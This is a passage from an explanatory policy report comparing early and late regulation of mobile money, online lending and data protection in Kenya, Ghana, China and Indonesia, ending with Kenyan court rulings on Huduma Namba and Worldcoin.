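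The audit did find issues that officials had not looked into. In the survey, 21 percent of customers said they stored money in M-Pesa, which made it look more like a savings account than the lawyers had assumed. The central bank commissioned an analysis of how much money stayed in accounts and for how long, and asked Safaricom how it handled complaints. It then made both part of its routine supervision, so the minister's intervention, whatever its motive, improved the data.

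### A statute seven years later

Kenya's *National Payment System Act* (2011) received assent on 2 December 2011 but took effect only on 24 March 2014. The Act bans anyone from running a payment service without the central bank's authorisation. The penalty is a fine of up to 500,000 shillings, up to three years in prison, or both. An authorisation lasts twelve months, and the central bank may change its conditions.

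The detailed regulations followed on 15 August 2014. By then Kenya had 26.2 million registered mobile money accounts, and 59 percent of adults were active users. According to GSMA, the regulations mostly turned into law what the central bank had already required in letters to operators.

They also required that customers' money be safe from the provider's creditors and that large trust funds be spread over more than one strong bank. Until then, customers had relied on the trust that Safaricom set up. Safaricom never failed, so nobody knows how well the trust would have protected them in a Kenyan court. In 2008, officials wondered what they would do with an applicant that lacked Safaricom's size and reputation. Kenya's good outcome is therefore weaker evidence for its method than it looks, because the method never faced its hardest test, the failure of a provider.

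The regulations also banned exclusive contracts with agents, seven years after Safaricom began building its network. That delay may have helped entrench the company, although Ghana banned exclusive partnerships with banks early and MTN still had 75 percent of the country's active accounts by 2017.

### How much did the rules matter?

A comparison of two countries can't show whether the rules made the difference. *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015) makes the broadest comparison, covering 22 developing countries, 14 of them in Africa, chosen to include roughly equal numbers of apparent successes and failures. A mobile money service is of little use until enough senders, receivers and agents have joined, so the study looked for "ignition", the point at which growth becomes self-sustaining.

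They judged that mobile money had taken off explosively in eight countries, including Kenya and Tanzania, taken off weakly in three, including Ghana, and failed in eight. It was too soon to tell for two countries, and they had too little information about one. They then looked at whether each country let phone companies run the service or required banks to lead it.

Seven of the eight explosive successes had light rules, and seven of the eight failures had heavier ones. If the rules made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in favour of light rules would occur about once in 200 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result could still mislead in other ways.

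Income may also help explain why mobile money succeeded in some countries and failed in others. Average income per person was about $1,000 in the typical country where it grew explosively and $2,300 in the typical country where it failed. People in poor countries with bad roads and few banks gain more from sending money by phone, and their governments may also be more willing to let a phone company offer the service. Evans and Pirchio acknowledge that their data cannot separate these effects.

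The researchers also had to use judgement in their classifications, because the figures were incomplete. For Burkina Faso, they had one company's report of 60,000 registered users after two years, and they took the lack of news about another company as a bad sign. For Ghana, they had no national figure for active users, so they estimated one from MTN's figure. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which promotes financial services for the poor, funded the study.

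Not every country fits this pattern. Bangladesh required banks to lead, and mobile money still took off there through bKash, a bank's affiliate that worked with most of the phone companies. Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso had the same regional rules on electronic money, but the service took off in Côte d'Ivoire and failed in Burkina Faso, so something other than those rules must explain the difference.

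Sri Lanka provides better evidence that bank-led rules hold a market back. Its first services, from 2007, were bank-centred and did not take off. In 2011 the central bank allowed non-banks to offer mobile money. The largest phone company entered the market in June 2012 and signed up a million customers in a year, though only a fifth of them were active. Sri Lanka's poverty and roads cannot have changed much in that time, so they probably don't explain the growth. Ghana's revival after 2011 also supports the case against requiring banks to lead, which therefore rests on changes within countries as well as comparisons between them.

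Other things also held Ghana back. CGAP's early study found that the market there for sending money home seemed limited, whereas Kenya already had a large one, with people using buses and friends to carry the cash. Identification was another barrier. A 2010 survey cited by Sawyer and Welch found that 90 percent of Ghanaian adults without bank accounts could not provide both the voter card and the proof of address required to open one. CGAP reported in 2015 that 92 percent of all adults had a suitable identity document. If both figures are right, proof of address was probably the main obstacle.

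CGAP's later comparison is more cautious than its early advice. Mattern and McKay (2018), in *Building Inclusive Payment Ecosystems in Tanzania and Ghana*, treat regulation as one of five ingredients, along with executives willing to invest, competition, connections between services, and uses that people care about. Tanzania had the flexible regulation that CGAP admired, but mobile money growth there still slowed after 2014. Mattern and McKay advise regulators to be careful about requiring connections between services early, because this could discourage investment. Providers in Tanzania spent a year negotiating the business rules for these connections among themselves.

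### The law Kenya did use

Kenya's central bank set conditions in a letter before Safaricom's mobile money service had any paying customers and before anyone had documented a harm. The letter was therefore close to an early law, which makes Kenya a poor example of a country that waited for evidence and then legislated. It is doubtful that a court would have enforced the letter against a phone company, because the powers behind it were untested. In practice, the central bank had influence over Safaricom because the company needed approval for each new feature and Vodafone feared damage to its reputation if criminals used the service.

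Both central banks therefore acted in advance, but their rules fixed different things. Ghana's guidelines depended on a forecast that banks would want millions of poor customers and would cooperate to reach them. When the forecast failed, the companies doing the work were in breach. Kenya's conditions described what customers and the authorities needed, so they took much less foresight to write and would have applied equally well if M-Pesa had remained a tool for repaying loans.

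The letters took more work afterwards. Central bank staff had to read the monthly returns, meet the company and decide on each request. This was manageable with one large applicant, but Zain's complaint shows how quickly case-by-case permission can look like favouritism once there are two. Some regulators have since formalised the approach in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision. The letters also covered only companies that moved money, so the central bank had no similar control over many of the phone-based lenders that came later.

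## What happened when online lending grew before the rules?

Safaricom asked Kenya's central bank for permission before it launched M-Pesa in 2007. China's first online lending platform opened the same year and needed no financial licence. In peer-to-peer lending, a website or app matches investors with people or small firms that want to borrow. The platform earns fees, and in the simplest form, the investors bear the loss when a borrower doesn't repay.

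China issued its main rules for online lending in August 2016, nine years after the industry began there. Indonesia regulated it that December, when its platforms were few and new. Kenya had a related problem with phone apps that lent small sums at high cost, and its parliament did not step in until 2021.

### China's platforms

More peer-to-peer lending took place in China from 2013 to 2018 than in the rest of the world combined, according to HKUST IEMS, a research institute at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. At the peak, 50 million investors had put in more than $150 billion, according to the Chinese news company Caixin (2020). Officials have put the peak number of platforms at about 5,000 (Xinhua, *China's P2P platform number falls to zero*, 2020) and at about 6,000 (Bloomberg, *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*).

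Many platforms did more than match lenders with borrowers. A platform could pool its investors' money, promise everyone a fixed return and lend as it liked. If the loans went bad, it could pay departing investors with money from new ones, and outsiders would not notice as long as the business kept growing. Some operators barely lent at all. Ezubao, which collapsed in December 2015, had taken about 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 people, mostly for projects that did not exist.

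Under the interim rules of August 2016, platforms could only introduce investors to borrowers. They could no longer pool money or guarantee repayment, and they had to keep customers' funds at a bank. Many could not survive on those terms. McKinsey's *What today's shake-out in China's peer-to-peer lending market means for fintech* reports that 300 platforms went out of business in the first half of 2018. More than 50 others defaulted in the first half of July, with estimated losses of 35 to 40 billion yuan. By 2020 there had been 2,590 problem platforms, according to Statista's *Total number of problematic peer-to-peer lending platforms in China*. In over 40 percent of those cases, the recorded problem was that the operator had run away.

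Officials then closed the remaining platforms. About 1,800 were still operating in July 2018. China Banking News reported that 29 were left in June 2020, three at the start of November and none by the middle of that month.

By August 2020, investors had been unable to collect over 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion) in debts, according to Bloomberg, or roughly 16,000 yuan for each of the 50 million people who had invested at the peak. Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reported that police had recovered assets worth about a tenth of the total by February 2021. The unpaid debt includes ordinary bad loans as well as fraud, and some borrowers may have repaid later, so the total is only a rough guide to the final loss.

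### Could China have acted sooner?

Lawmakers would have needed little foresight to write the rules earlier. Taking money from the public with a promise to repay it is an old business, and the risk that someone will steal the money is just as old. Parson had such cases in mind when he said a new technology can do harm in an old way. The main safeguard, holding customers' money in trust, was also familiar. In 2007 M-Pesa was already keeping its customers' cash in a trust account at a commercial bank.

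American regulators acted early, using a law they already had. In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the sale of investments, decided that loans sold through the platform Prosper were securities, so platforms had to register and disclose their risks. The American industry survived, though China's market was ten times as large at its peak, according to HKUST IEMS. Registration may have kept some useful lending out of the American market along with the fraud.

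China's officials also had warnings. In 2011, five years before the interim rules, the banking regulator sent banks a notice listing the risks of peer-to-peer platforms, including that a platform might start taking deposits illegally. Chinese criminal law already prohibited taking deposits from the public without permission, so a complete gap in the law can't explain what happened. One investor, who had lost 200,000 yuan, complained to the South China Morning Post that "regulatory oversight and law enforcement have turned out to be inadequate" (*A 71-year-old victim’s tale reveals extent of greed*).

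By the end of 2015 the harm was well documented, so even someone who sincerely wanted to wait for evidence would have wanted rules by then at the latest. This timing weakens China as an argument for early law, because it shows the harm of ignoring evidence more clearly than the harm of waiting for it. A rule made in 2011 would have been an early law based on a forecast that turned out to be right, but officials at the time could have made other plausible forecasts about online finance that turned out wrong.

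Most of the closures came after the rules, which could also be used to argue for waiting. A sound platform can fail if investors panic, because it can't call in its loans on the day they all want their money back. Some of the losses in 2018 probably happened this way because of the late tightening. But a rule against pooling made in 2011 would have affected far fewer platforms and investors, so the panic was also a consequence of the delay.

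China doesn't fit well with the part of Collingridge's dilemma that says a technology is hard to control once it is established. Its online lending industry had thousands of firms and 50 million investors, yet a strong government was able to abolish it in about four years. But the state could not return most of the money, and it also shut down the honest platforms, which had lent to small firms and individuals whom banks served badly.

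### Indonesia's early rule

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority, the OJK, enacted Regulation 77 on 28 December 2016, according to *Peer-to-Peer Lending Regulation Released by OJK* (Molina, Nugraha and Adzkia, 2017). The OJK said that the number of financial technology firms of all kinds had risen from 51 to 135 that year, and that it wanted to protect consumers' money and data. The rule came early for Indonesia, but officials could already learn from the disaster in China, where Ezubao had collapsed a year before and interim rules were four months old.

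Platforms had to register with the OJK and then apply for a licence. They had to have a minimum amount of capital, pass customers' money through escrow accounts at a bank, and limit the loans they arranged to 2 billion rupiah per borrower.

The registered firms grew quickly, lending at least 13.8 trillion rupiah (about $944 million) in the first nine months of 2018. The Jakarta Post (2018) quoted an industry representative who partly credited the regulation, but companies often welcome rules that keep rivals out, so his praise is weak evidence. The later figures are more informative. *Utang Pinjol Warga Indonesia Tembus Rp103,7 Triliun, Bertambah Rp1,6 Triliun Sebulan* (Akhir, 2026) reports that borrowers owed online lenders 103.73 trillion rupiah, a little under $6 billion, in May 2026.

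The share of licensed lenders' loans more than 90 days overdue rose from 4.73 percent in August 2026 to 5.36 percent in September, above the OJK's 5 percent threshold (Saputra, 2026, *Lampaui Ambang Batas Aman, TWP90 Fintech Lending Jadi 5,36% per September 2026*). That is worrying, but it reflects bad loans rather than operators running away with the money. Banks have also become the main source of funds, so much of the loss from a bad loan now falls on institutions better able to absorb it than a Chinese pensioner was. Regulation 77 didn't require bank funding, but that funding may explain the industry's stability just as well as the escrow accounts do.

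Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) reports that the OJK has also removed many peer-to-peer lenders from its register, mostly for late licence applications or illicit conduct.

Regulation 77 set no ceiling on interest, and the industry association's guidelines filled many such gaps. The OJK replaced the regulation in 2022 but issued technical guidance for the new one only in November 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Indonesia Financial Services Authority introduces implementing regulation on peer-to-peer lending business* (2023). Relying on the association later caused trouble. In March 2026 Indonesia's competition authority fined 97 lenders a total of 755 billion rupiah, about $42 million, for fixing interest rates. The lenders replied that the OJK, their supervisor, had directed them, and one point in dispute was an order it had given only orally, according to Hutauruk's *Batas Wewenang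 OJK dan KPPU Jadi Sorotan dalam Kasus Bunga Pindar* (2026).

On 22 October 2026, a court annulled the Rp 755 billion in fines against 97 online lenders, partly because a company can't be punished for following its supervisor's directions (Saputra, 2026, *Pengadilan Batalkan Putusan KPPU, Denda Rp 755 Miliar ke 97 Fintech Pinjol*). The competition authority has appealed. A 2025 circular now sets the cost ceiling in writing. Kenya's letters to Safaricom were also informal, but they gave the company written evidence it could show a judge.

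### The apps outside the register

Regulation 77 did much less about lenders who never applied. In April 2019, an OJK official told The Jakarta Post that the regulation was meant to prevent unlicensed platforms, but that anyone could easily set one up. These platforms lent readily and charged high interest, fees and fines. By November, the OJK had found 1,369 illegal platforms in about a year, some running on servers in China and the United States (The Jakarta Post, 2019). China's crackdown may have pushed some operators abroad, though a server's location doesn't show who owns the app.

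Officials have continued to find many illegal lenders. Satgas PASTI (2025), the government's task force against illegal finance, stopped 11,873 illegal online lenders between 2017 and 12 November 2025. In 2025 the authorities blocked 2,263 of them by November, along with 2,422 phone numbers linked to illegal debt collectors (Indonesian National Police, 2025). These counts rise with enforcement effort as well as with crime, and an operator with ten apps may be counted ten times.

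The figures for 2026 are less clear. In April, Satgas PASTI (2026) reported that it had stopped 951 illegal lenders in the first three months of the year. People filed 8,515 complaints about illegal loans in those months, according to ANTARA, the national news agency. In August, Satgas PASTI (2026) gave the same figure of 951 for January to July, so either it stopped no illegal lenders between April and July or it did not update the count.

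Illegal lenders come back because they can easily resume business after being blocked and because people still want their loans. In *Pinjol Ilegal Masih Bermunculan, OJK Ungkap 951 Entitas Dihentikan* (Saputra, 2026), the OJK's head of consumer protection explained that operators of a blocked lender can change its name, app, website, phone numbers and bank accounts. Some also run their systems from abroad. In *Berantas Pinjol Ilegal Tak Cukup Blokir Aplikasi, Akses Kredit Legal Perlu Diperluas* (Pradewo, 2026), Nailul Huda, an economist at the Indonesian research group Celios, said that people whom licensed lenders turn down often go to illegal ones, which misuse their personal data and intimidate them when they fall behind.

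If Huda is right, stricter rules for licensed lenders can send some borrowers to worse lenders. Christy, a law student, concluded in the thesis *The Urgency to Impose Criminal Sanction for the Illegal Peer-to-Peer Lending Service* that Regulation 77 had not protected the public from illegal lenders, and called for criminal penalties. Such penalties might deter operators inside Indonesia but would do less about those abroad.

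### Kenya's loan apps

The legal definition of banking that had let Safaricom run M-Pesa without a banking licence also excluded companies that lent through phone apps without taking deposits, so the central bank had no power over them.

The apps lent quickly and without collateral. Many copied the contact list from the borrower's phone, and when a payment was late, a collector could call the borrower's relatives or employer to shame the borrower into paying. *Central Bank licenses 42 more digital credit providers* (Owuor, 2025) lists the public's concerns as high costs, unethical debt collection and misuse of personal data. CGAP reported in 2018 that about half of Kenya's digital borrowers had repaid late and roughly one in eight had defaulted. Those figures include loans that banks made by phone, so the unregulated apps don't account for all the late payments and defaults.

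Parliament amended the Central Bank of Kenya Act in December 2021 to bring digital lenders under the central bank, and regulations followed in March 2022. The rules require lenders to have a licence and forbid debt collectors from threatening borrowers or shaming them by contacting people on their phone lists. By then lawmakers had plenty of evidence and could target specific practices that nobody would have thought to name in 2007. A rule written in 2007 would probably have dealt with interest rates and missed the use of contact lists, much as British MPs in 1908 focused on dust. Of the three countries, Kenya's experience best supports waiting, at least for a while.

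Applying the rules has taken much longer than writing them. The central bank has received more than 800 applications since March 2022 (Central Bank of Kenya, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers*, 2026). It had licensed 195 lenders by December 2025 and 281 by 1 October 2026 (Capital FM, *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281*, 2026), so after four and a half years about two in three applications had not led to a licence. Checking each applicant's business model, owners and consumer protection is slow, and the bank can't check companies that never apply. In July it asked the public to report unlicensed apps (Kamau, *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps*, 2026).

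Lending has kept growing despite the rules. Outstanding digital loans reached 153.8 billion shillings, about $1.18 billion, in June 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Some of that increase may come from counting newly licensed lenders. More credit isn't always good for borrowers, and Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341* reports that more Kenyans are borrowing for food and fees.

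### Harm, credit and the power to close firms

| | China | Indonesia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | August 2016, nine years after the first platform | December 2016, while the industry was new | 2021–22, after widespread complaints |
| Main harm | Investors lost savings | Illegal lenders overcharge and harass borrowers | Lenders overcharged and shamed borrowers |
| Credit from the sector in 2026 | None; the last platform closed in 2020 | About $6 billion outstanding | About $1.2 billion outstanding |
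| Closing firms | The state closed them all | Licensed firms can be removed; illegal ones return | Licensing is slow; the central bank relies partly on tips |

The last two credit figures come to roughly $20 per resident in both Indonesia and Kenya, so regulating early did not clearly leave Indonesians with less access to online loans. Kenyans are poorer, though, so the same debt is larger relative to their incomes. The comparison leaves out illegal loans, for which there are no good counts.

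The type of harm, whether lost investor money or harassed borrowers, probably matters more than the date of the rules. A platform that depends on other people's savings has to win their trust. It advertises, needs bank accounts and gains from showing a licence, which cautious investors have a reason to check for. An illegal lender risks its own money and needs only a phone number and a borrower in a hurry, and someone who has to pay school fees by Friday is unlikely to check a register. Regulation 77 was therefore well suited to preventing a Chinese-style collapse but poorly suited to stopping harassment, and its record so far is about what one would expect.

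This also limits the case against waiting. Most of the savings lost in China were never recovered, so no later rule could repair the damage done by delay, and a simple escrow rule would probably have prevented much of it. A ban on harassment can still help borrowers if it passes late, once officials can enforce it, but not people who have already lost a job or a friend over a loan. An earlier ban would have helped Kenyans only if the central bank had been able to find the apps, and Indonesia's task force has been trying to find such apps since 2017.

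The threats worked because the lender had the borrower's contacts. A financial licence gives a regulator some control over how a lender uses those contacts, but only if the lender has applied for one. Data protection law covers anyone who holds such data, licensed or not, and Kenya's data protection authority has fined lenders under it.

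## Do data protection laws written ahead of a data economy protect anyone?

Data protection laws limit what anyone may do with information about identifiable people, whether the holder is a loan app, a hospital or a ministry. Most require the holder to give a lawful reason for using the information and to let people see and correct it, and they create a regulator to hear complaints. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted one over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

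Many later adopters of data protection laws were poor countries where few firms kept electronic records when parliament voted. The laws came before these countries had much of a data economy, but after richer countries had documented the harms.

### Why legislate so soon?

One reason countries pass these laws early is trade with Europe. EU law restricts companies from sending personal data to countries that don't protect it well enough. If the European Commission declares a country's protection adequate, companies can send data there freely. Otherwise, a firm in Nairobi that answers calls for a French bank needs special contract terms or some other safeguard, which costs money and may lead the bank to take its work elsewhere.

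The EU's power to set standards beyond its borders is known as the Brussels effect. It works partly through companies, which may find it cheaper to run one system that meets EU rules than a different one in each country, and partly through governments that copy EU law, as some now do with AI. CEPA, a think tank that maps the spread of EU privacy law, says countries copy it partly to keep data flowing with Europe and partly because they share Europe's concerns. Cape Verde and Kenya have in turn given their neighbours a reason to legislate by restricting data transfers to countries with inadequate protection.

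Governments that hoped their data protection laws would earn them an EU adequacy decision have been slow to get one. Brazil obtained its decision in January 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The French law firm Gide reported that several African countries had applied and none had succeeded. The European Commission considers whether the regulator works in practice as well as the text of the law, so a government that only passes a law is unlikely to qualify.

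Treaties are another reason countries pass these laws. The Council of Europe opened Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on data protection, in 1981, and Cape Verde is one of the non-European states that have joined. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, adopted an act that obliges its members to pass a law and set up a regulator. The act is modelled on the EU's older data protection directive. ConsentStack's *Privacy Regulations in Cape Verde*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, says about two-thirds of ECOWAS members have passed a law. In 2013 the Southern African bloc, SADC, only invited its members to adopt a model law, and Gide saw little follow-up.

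A government that legislates for these reasons is responding more to foreign officials than to its own citizens. It is likely to pass a statute before it sets up a regulator, because it can show a treaty partner the statute as soon as parliament votes, while a regulator costs money every year and may investigate the government itself.

### Laws without regulators

Cape Verde, an island state of about half a million people, passed Africa's first comprehensive data protection law in January 2001. Data Protection Africa's *Cabo Verde Data Protection Factsheet* says the law closely mirrored European laws because the country's legal system draws largely on Portugal's. The law, *Lei nº 133/V/2001* (2001), assigned supervision to the National Assembly. Parliament did not set out the responsibilities of a specialised data protection commission until 2013. INCV's official bulletin (2015) recorded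 the appointment of an economist as the commission's secretary.

Members of the National Assembly may have done some supervising in the meantime, though a parliament is poorly equipped to inspect a bank's computers. The delay probably did little damage at first, since there was little data to misuse. But without a regulator, nobody was recording harms, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence either way.

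Long gaps are not confined to small states.

| Country | Statute | When it could be applied in full | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Verde | January 2001 | Law on the regulator's duties in 2013; secretary appointed in 2015 | 12 to 14 years |
| South Africa | 2013 | Fully in force in July 2021 | About 8 years |
| Kenya | November 2019 | First commissioner appointed in November 2020; detailed regulations in 2021 | 1 to 2 years |
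| Indonesia | October 2022 | No agency by early November 2026 | Over 4 years so far |

Across Africa, the gap between the number of countries with a data protection law and the number with a working regulator has narrowed. *Data Governance Across Africa*, a map maintained by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, showed 44 countries with a law and 37 with a working regulator in April 2026. *Businesses face compliance surge as 45 African countries enact data laws* (Akintaro, 2026) reported that Yellow Card, a company that moves money in digital currencies, counted 45 and 39. These figures imply that at least six or seven countries have a law but no working regulator. A few years earlier, when only 32 countries had laws, the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative named ten countries in that position, according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African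 DPA Report*.

Uganda was one of those ten. In July 2025 it obtained its first criminal conviction for misusing data and imprisoned a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). So a law can go unused for years and still be useful later if someone eventually applies it.

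Even a working regulator may be weak. IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation* reports that Bridget Andere of Access Now, another digital rights group, told a forum that the two main obstacles in Africa were exemptions in the laws and regulators' lack of independence.

### Indonesia's missing agency

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 17 October 2022 is a framework law, which sets principles and powers and leaves the detail to later decrees or rules. It allowed two years to set up an agency that would answer to the president and penalise organisations that misused data or failed to protect it. The law's history is a more useful test of what a statute can do without an agency than of strictly early legislation, because large leaks had already happened in Indonesia before it passed.

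In June 2024, four months before the two years ended, attackers used ransomware to encrypt files at a temporary national data centre that the communications ministry ran in Surabaya for other parts of the government. They demanded $8 million, and the government refused to pay. The attack disrupted services at more than 200 public bodies, including immigration checks at airports, and much of the data had no backup.

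An agency might not have prevented this, and it would have had trouble fining anyone because organisations were still in their transition period. But it could have asked the operators where the backups were. The ministry responsible for enforcing the law in the meantime also ran the data centre, so officials would have had to investigate their own department.

When the two years ended, the government had not issued the decree needed to create the agency. The Jakarta Post's *Govt moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (2024) reported that hackers had stolen millions of items of data in a string of recent incidents and sold them on the dark web.

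The agency still did not exist two years after that. Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that the final draft of the decree was with President Prabowo Subianto. Officials had started drafting it in late 2022. The president gave formal permission to proceed in March 2025, ministries discussed the text until September, and the law ministry began checking it against other laws in October. The communications ministry was preparing a task force to cover the handover. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* already lists Indonesia among countries that have introduced a new agency, which is a reason for some caution about worldwide counts of regulators.

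The detailed rules took almost as long. Rajah & Tann's *PDP Law Updates* (2026) dates the main implementing regulation to 16 July 2026, three years and nine months after the law. The law firm was surprised that the government had not officially published the regulation, although lawyers were already sharing copies. In September, Juwita's *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (2026) reported that enforcement was still waiting for the president to approve the agency.

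Until then, the communications ministry's directorate for supervising digital space enforces the law, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The new agency may remain close to the ministry. Under a draft decree described by the Indonesian law firm AHP (2026), it would start with the staff and resources of the ministry's own data protection unit. The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said in July that the agency would operate independently but report to the president through the ministry, according to RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026). Borrowing trained staff is a sensible way to start quickly, but reporting through the ministry is harder to defend because the ministry ran the data centre in Surabaya.

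More laws might not have helped. Lebang (2026), in *Indonesia's cybersecurity needs more than a law*, argues that the national cybersecurity agency already had powers it did not use. The Indonesian jurist Mochtar Kusumaatmadja counted institutions as part of the law, so he would probably have considered the 2022 statute incomplete.

### Kenya's identity card

Kenya's Data Protection Act took effect on 25 November 2019, when the government was already building a national identity system. Parliament had authorised the system in 2018, and officials had collected personal and biometric data across the country in March 2019. In an early challenge to the system, the High Court ruled that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates for it was unconstitutional. The court also directed the government not to process the data it had already collected until the new Act was implemented.

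On 18 November 2020 the interior minister nevertheless announced the rollout of the Huduma Card, the identity card based on that data. The Katiba Institute, which litigates to uphold the constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai sued. Vellum's *What next for Huduma Cards* notes that they filed the case on 24 November, days after the president had appointed Kenya's first Data Protection Commissioner, so her office was not ready to handle complaints.

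In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the High Court of Kenya first had to decide who could sue. The Act lets a "data subject", a living person whose data is at issue, complain to the Commissioner, and Kenyan law generally makes people use such a procedure before going to court. The judge turned Ghai away for this reason. The Katiba Institute, as an organisation, has no personal data, so it could not complain to the Commissioner and was free to go to court. It did not have to show that the card had harmed it, because a public-spirited body can sue over an issue of public interest.

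The court then had to decide whether the Act governed data that officials had collected eight months before it took effect. Courts normally presume that a law is not retroactive. The judge held that this one was, because Kenyans' right to privacy came from the 2010 constitution and the Act only gave effect to it. He said the state had acted before the law was in place and had to accept the consequences.

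That left section 31, which requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment describes the planned use and its purpose, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. The government had not done one. On 14 October 2021 the court quashed the rollout and ordered the government to complete an assessment first.

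By the time Kenya's digital ID was ruled illegal, the government had spent about 10 billion shillings (roughly $90 million) and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The duty to carry out an impact assessment only requires producing information, but it was enough to stop a national programme.

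Officials might still have written an assessment and carried on with the scheme, Huduma Namba. University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* describes the ruling as the beginning of the end for it, and reports that the court paused its successor, Maisha Namba, because the government had again failed to do an assessment. This second lapse suggests that the first ruling affected Huduma Namba more than it changed officials' habits.

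The Act's drafters would have known about Huduma Namba, because the identity system was in the news and in court while parliament worked on the bill. Worldcoin is a better example of a law applied to something its drafters had not foreseen.

### Iris scans for tokens

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency and digital identity project from the American company Tools for Humanity. Its operators pay people in tokens to have their eyes scanned by a metal sphere called the Orb. The scans are meant to show that each account belongs to a different person. In Kenya the payment was worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination* says that data collection there began as early as May 2021 and that more than 350,000 Kenyans signed up within a week of the launch in 2023.

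The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) sets out the Commissioner's account of events before the launch. Her office discovered the project in March 2022 and asked the company for its legal basis. In June the company's lawyers sent an impact assessment. The office found it unconvincing and told the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it could give a clear lawful basis. On 14 September the lawyers replied that their clients would go ahead anyway. The same office's certificate registering the company's German affiliate as a data controller, an organisation that decides how to use personal data, is dated the next day. The American company got its certificate in April 2023. In May the office ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data.

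Worldcoin did not stop, and in July 2023 crowds queued to have their eyes scanned. The regulator had known about the project for 16 months by then. The government suspended the project on 2 August, and the Commissioner cancelled both certificates in September. Her office also went to court for orders to secure the data, according to the judgment published by Kenya Law (2024). Prosecutors dropped their investigation in June 2024, according to TV47's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from Kenyans in 2023*.

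Fines would have achieved little. Kenya's maximum is 5 million shillings, enough to pay for about 714 sign-ups at the July price, or 1 percent of turnover, which would have been zero because the German affiliate had told the regulator that it had no revenue yet.

The Katiba Institute and four other groups sued in August 2023, and Justice Aburili ruled on 5 May 2025. The company argued that people had volunteered, but the Act requires consent to be "express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed". The judge found that operators had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. The company had asked for one broad consent to cover several purposes, although the regulations require a separate consent for each. It had also not properly explained the risks, and had offered tokens that people short of money would find hard to refuse.

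The point about tokens is the most open to dispute. Researchers pay volunteers in medical trials, and few people think payment alone invalidates consent. The judge wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens", which could imply that poor people can't decide for themselves what to sell. Her reasoning is stronger when she combines payment with ignorance. People can't change an iris as they can a password, and someone paid to sign up quickly has little reason to ask where the scan will go.

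Unlike the government in the Huduma case, the company had submitted an impact assessment. A judge needs expertise to decide that an assessment is inadequate, though not to see that one is missing. Here the judge relied on the Commissioner's detailed account and supporting evidence. She also found that three of the organisations involved, including the Kenyan agent, had collected data without registering, that the company had sent data abroad without showing that it was protected there, and that nobody had obtained approval for the Orb under a 2010 regulation on communications equipment.

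Courts traditionally use judicial review to control public bodies, so the judge had to decide whether she could make such orders against a private company. She held that Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private companies too. She barred the companies from collecting more scans without an adequate assessment or by using tokens to obtain consent. She also quashed their decision to collect the data and gave them seven days to erase it under the Commissioner's supervision.

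The Commissioner confirmed the deletion in a notice of 20 January 2026, more than eight months later, according to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026). TV47 reports that Worldcoin has not resumed collection in Kenya. An outside supervisor can watch a company erase its files but would struggle to prove that no copy survives. Even so, the people whose eyes Worldcoin scanned got a better remedy than the Chinese investors who lost their savings.

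### What made the difference?

Worldcoin's technology was new, but obtaining something valuable from people who don't understand what they are giving away is an old kind of harm. The Act's wording helped because its drafters in 2019 wrote about consent and high-risk uses of data, not particular devices or business models, so they did not need to foresee the Orb. Kenya's central bank had taken the same approach in its 2007 letter to Safaricom.

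General wording also left room for argument. The company's lawyers relied on European guidance to claim several legal bases for the same use of data, but the Commissioner replied that Kenya's regulations allow only one. This at least suggests that Kenyan officials had adapted the borrowed law. Berkowitz and colleagues found that borrowed laws tended to work better when countries did so.

But Indonesia's law contains similar principles, so the wording can't explain why the two countries' experiences differed. Kenya also had groups able to sue and judges willing to rule against the government. Neither came from the Data Protection Act, which lets only data subjects complain to the Commissioner. The 2010 constitution lets anyone go to court in the public interest, and without that rule the Katiba Institute could not have brought either case.

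Kenya's Act helped mainly by turning a broad right into duties that a judge could check, such as whether an organisation had registered or done an assessment. The court had used the constitution alone against the collection of DNA, so Kenya might have managed without the Act. But a judge asked only whether an identity card violates privacy has a much harder question to answer, and might well have deferred to the government.

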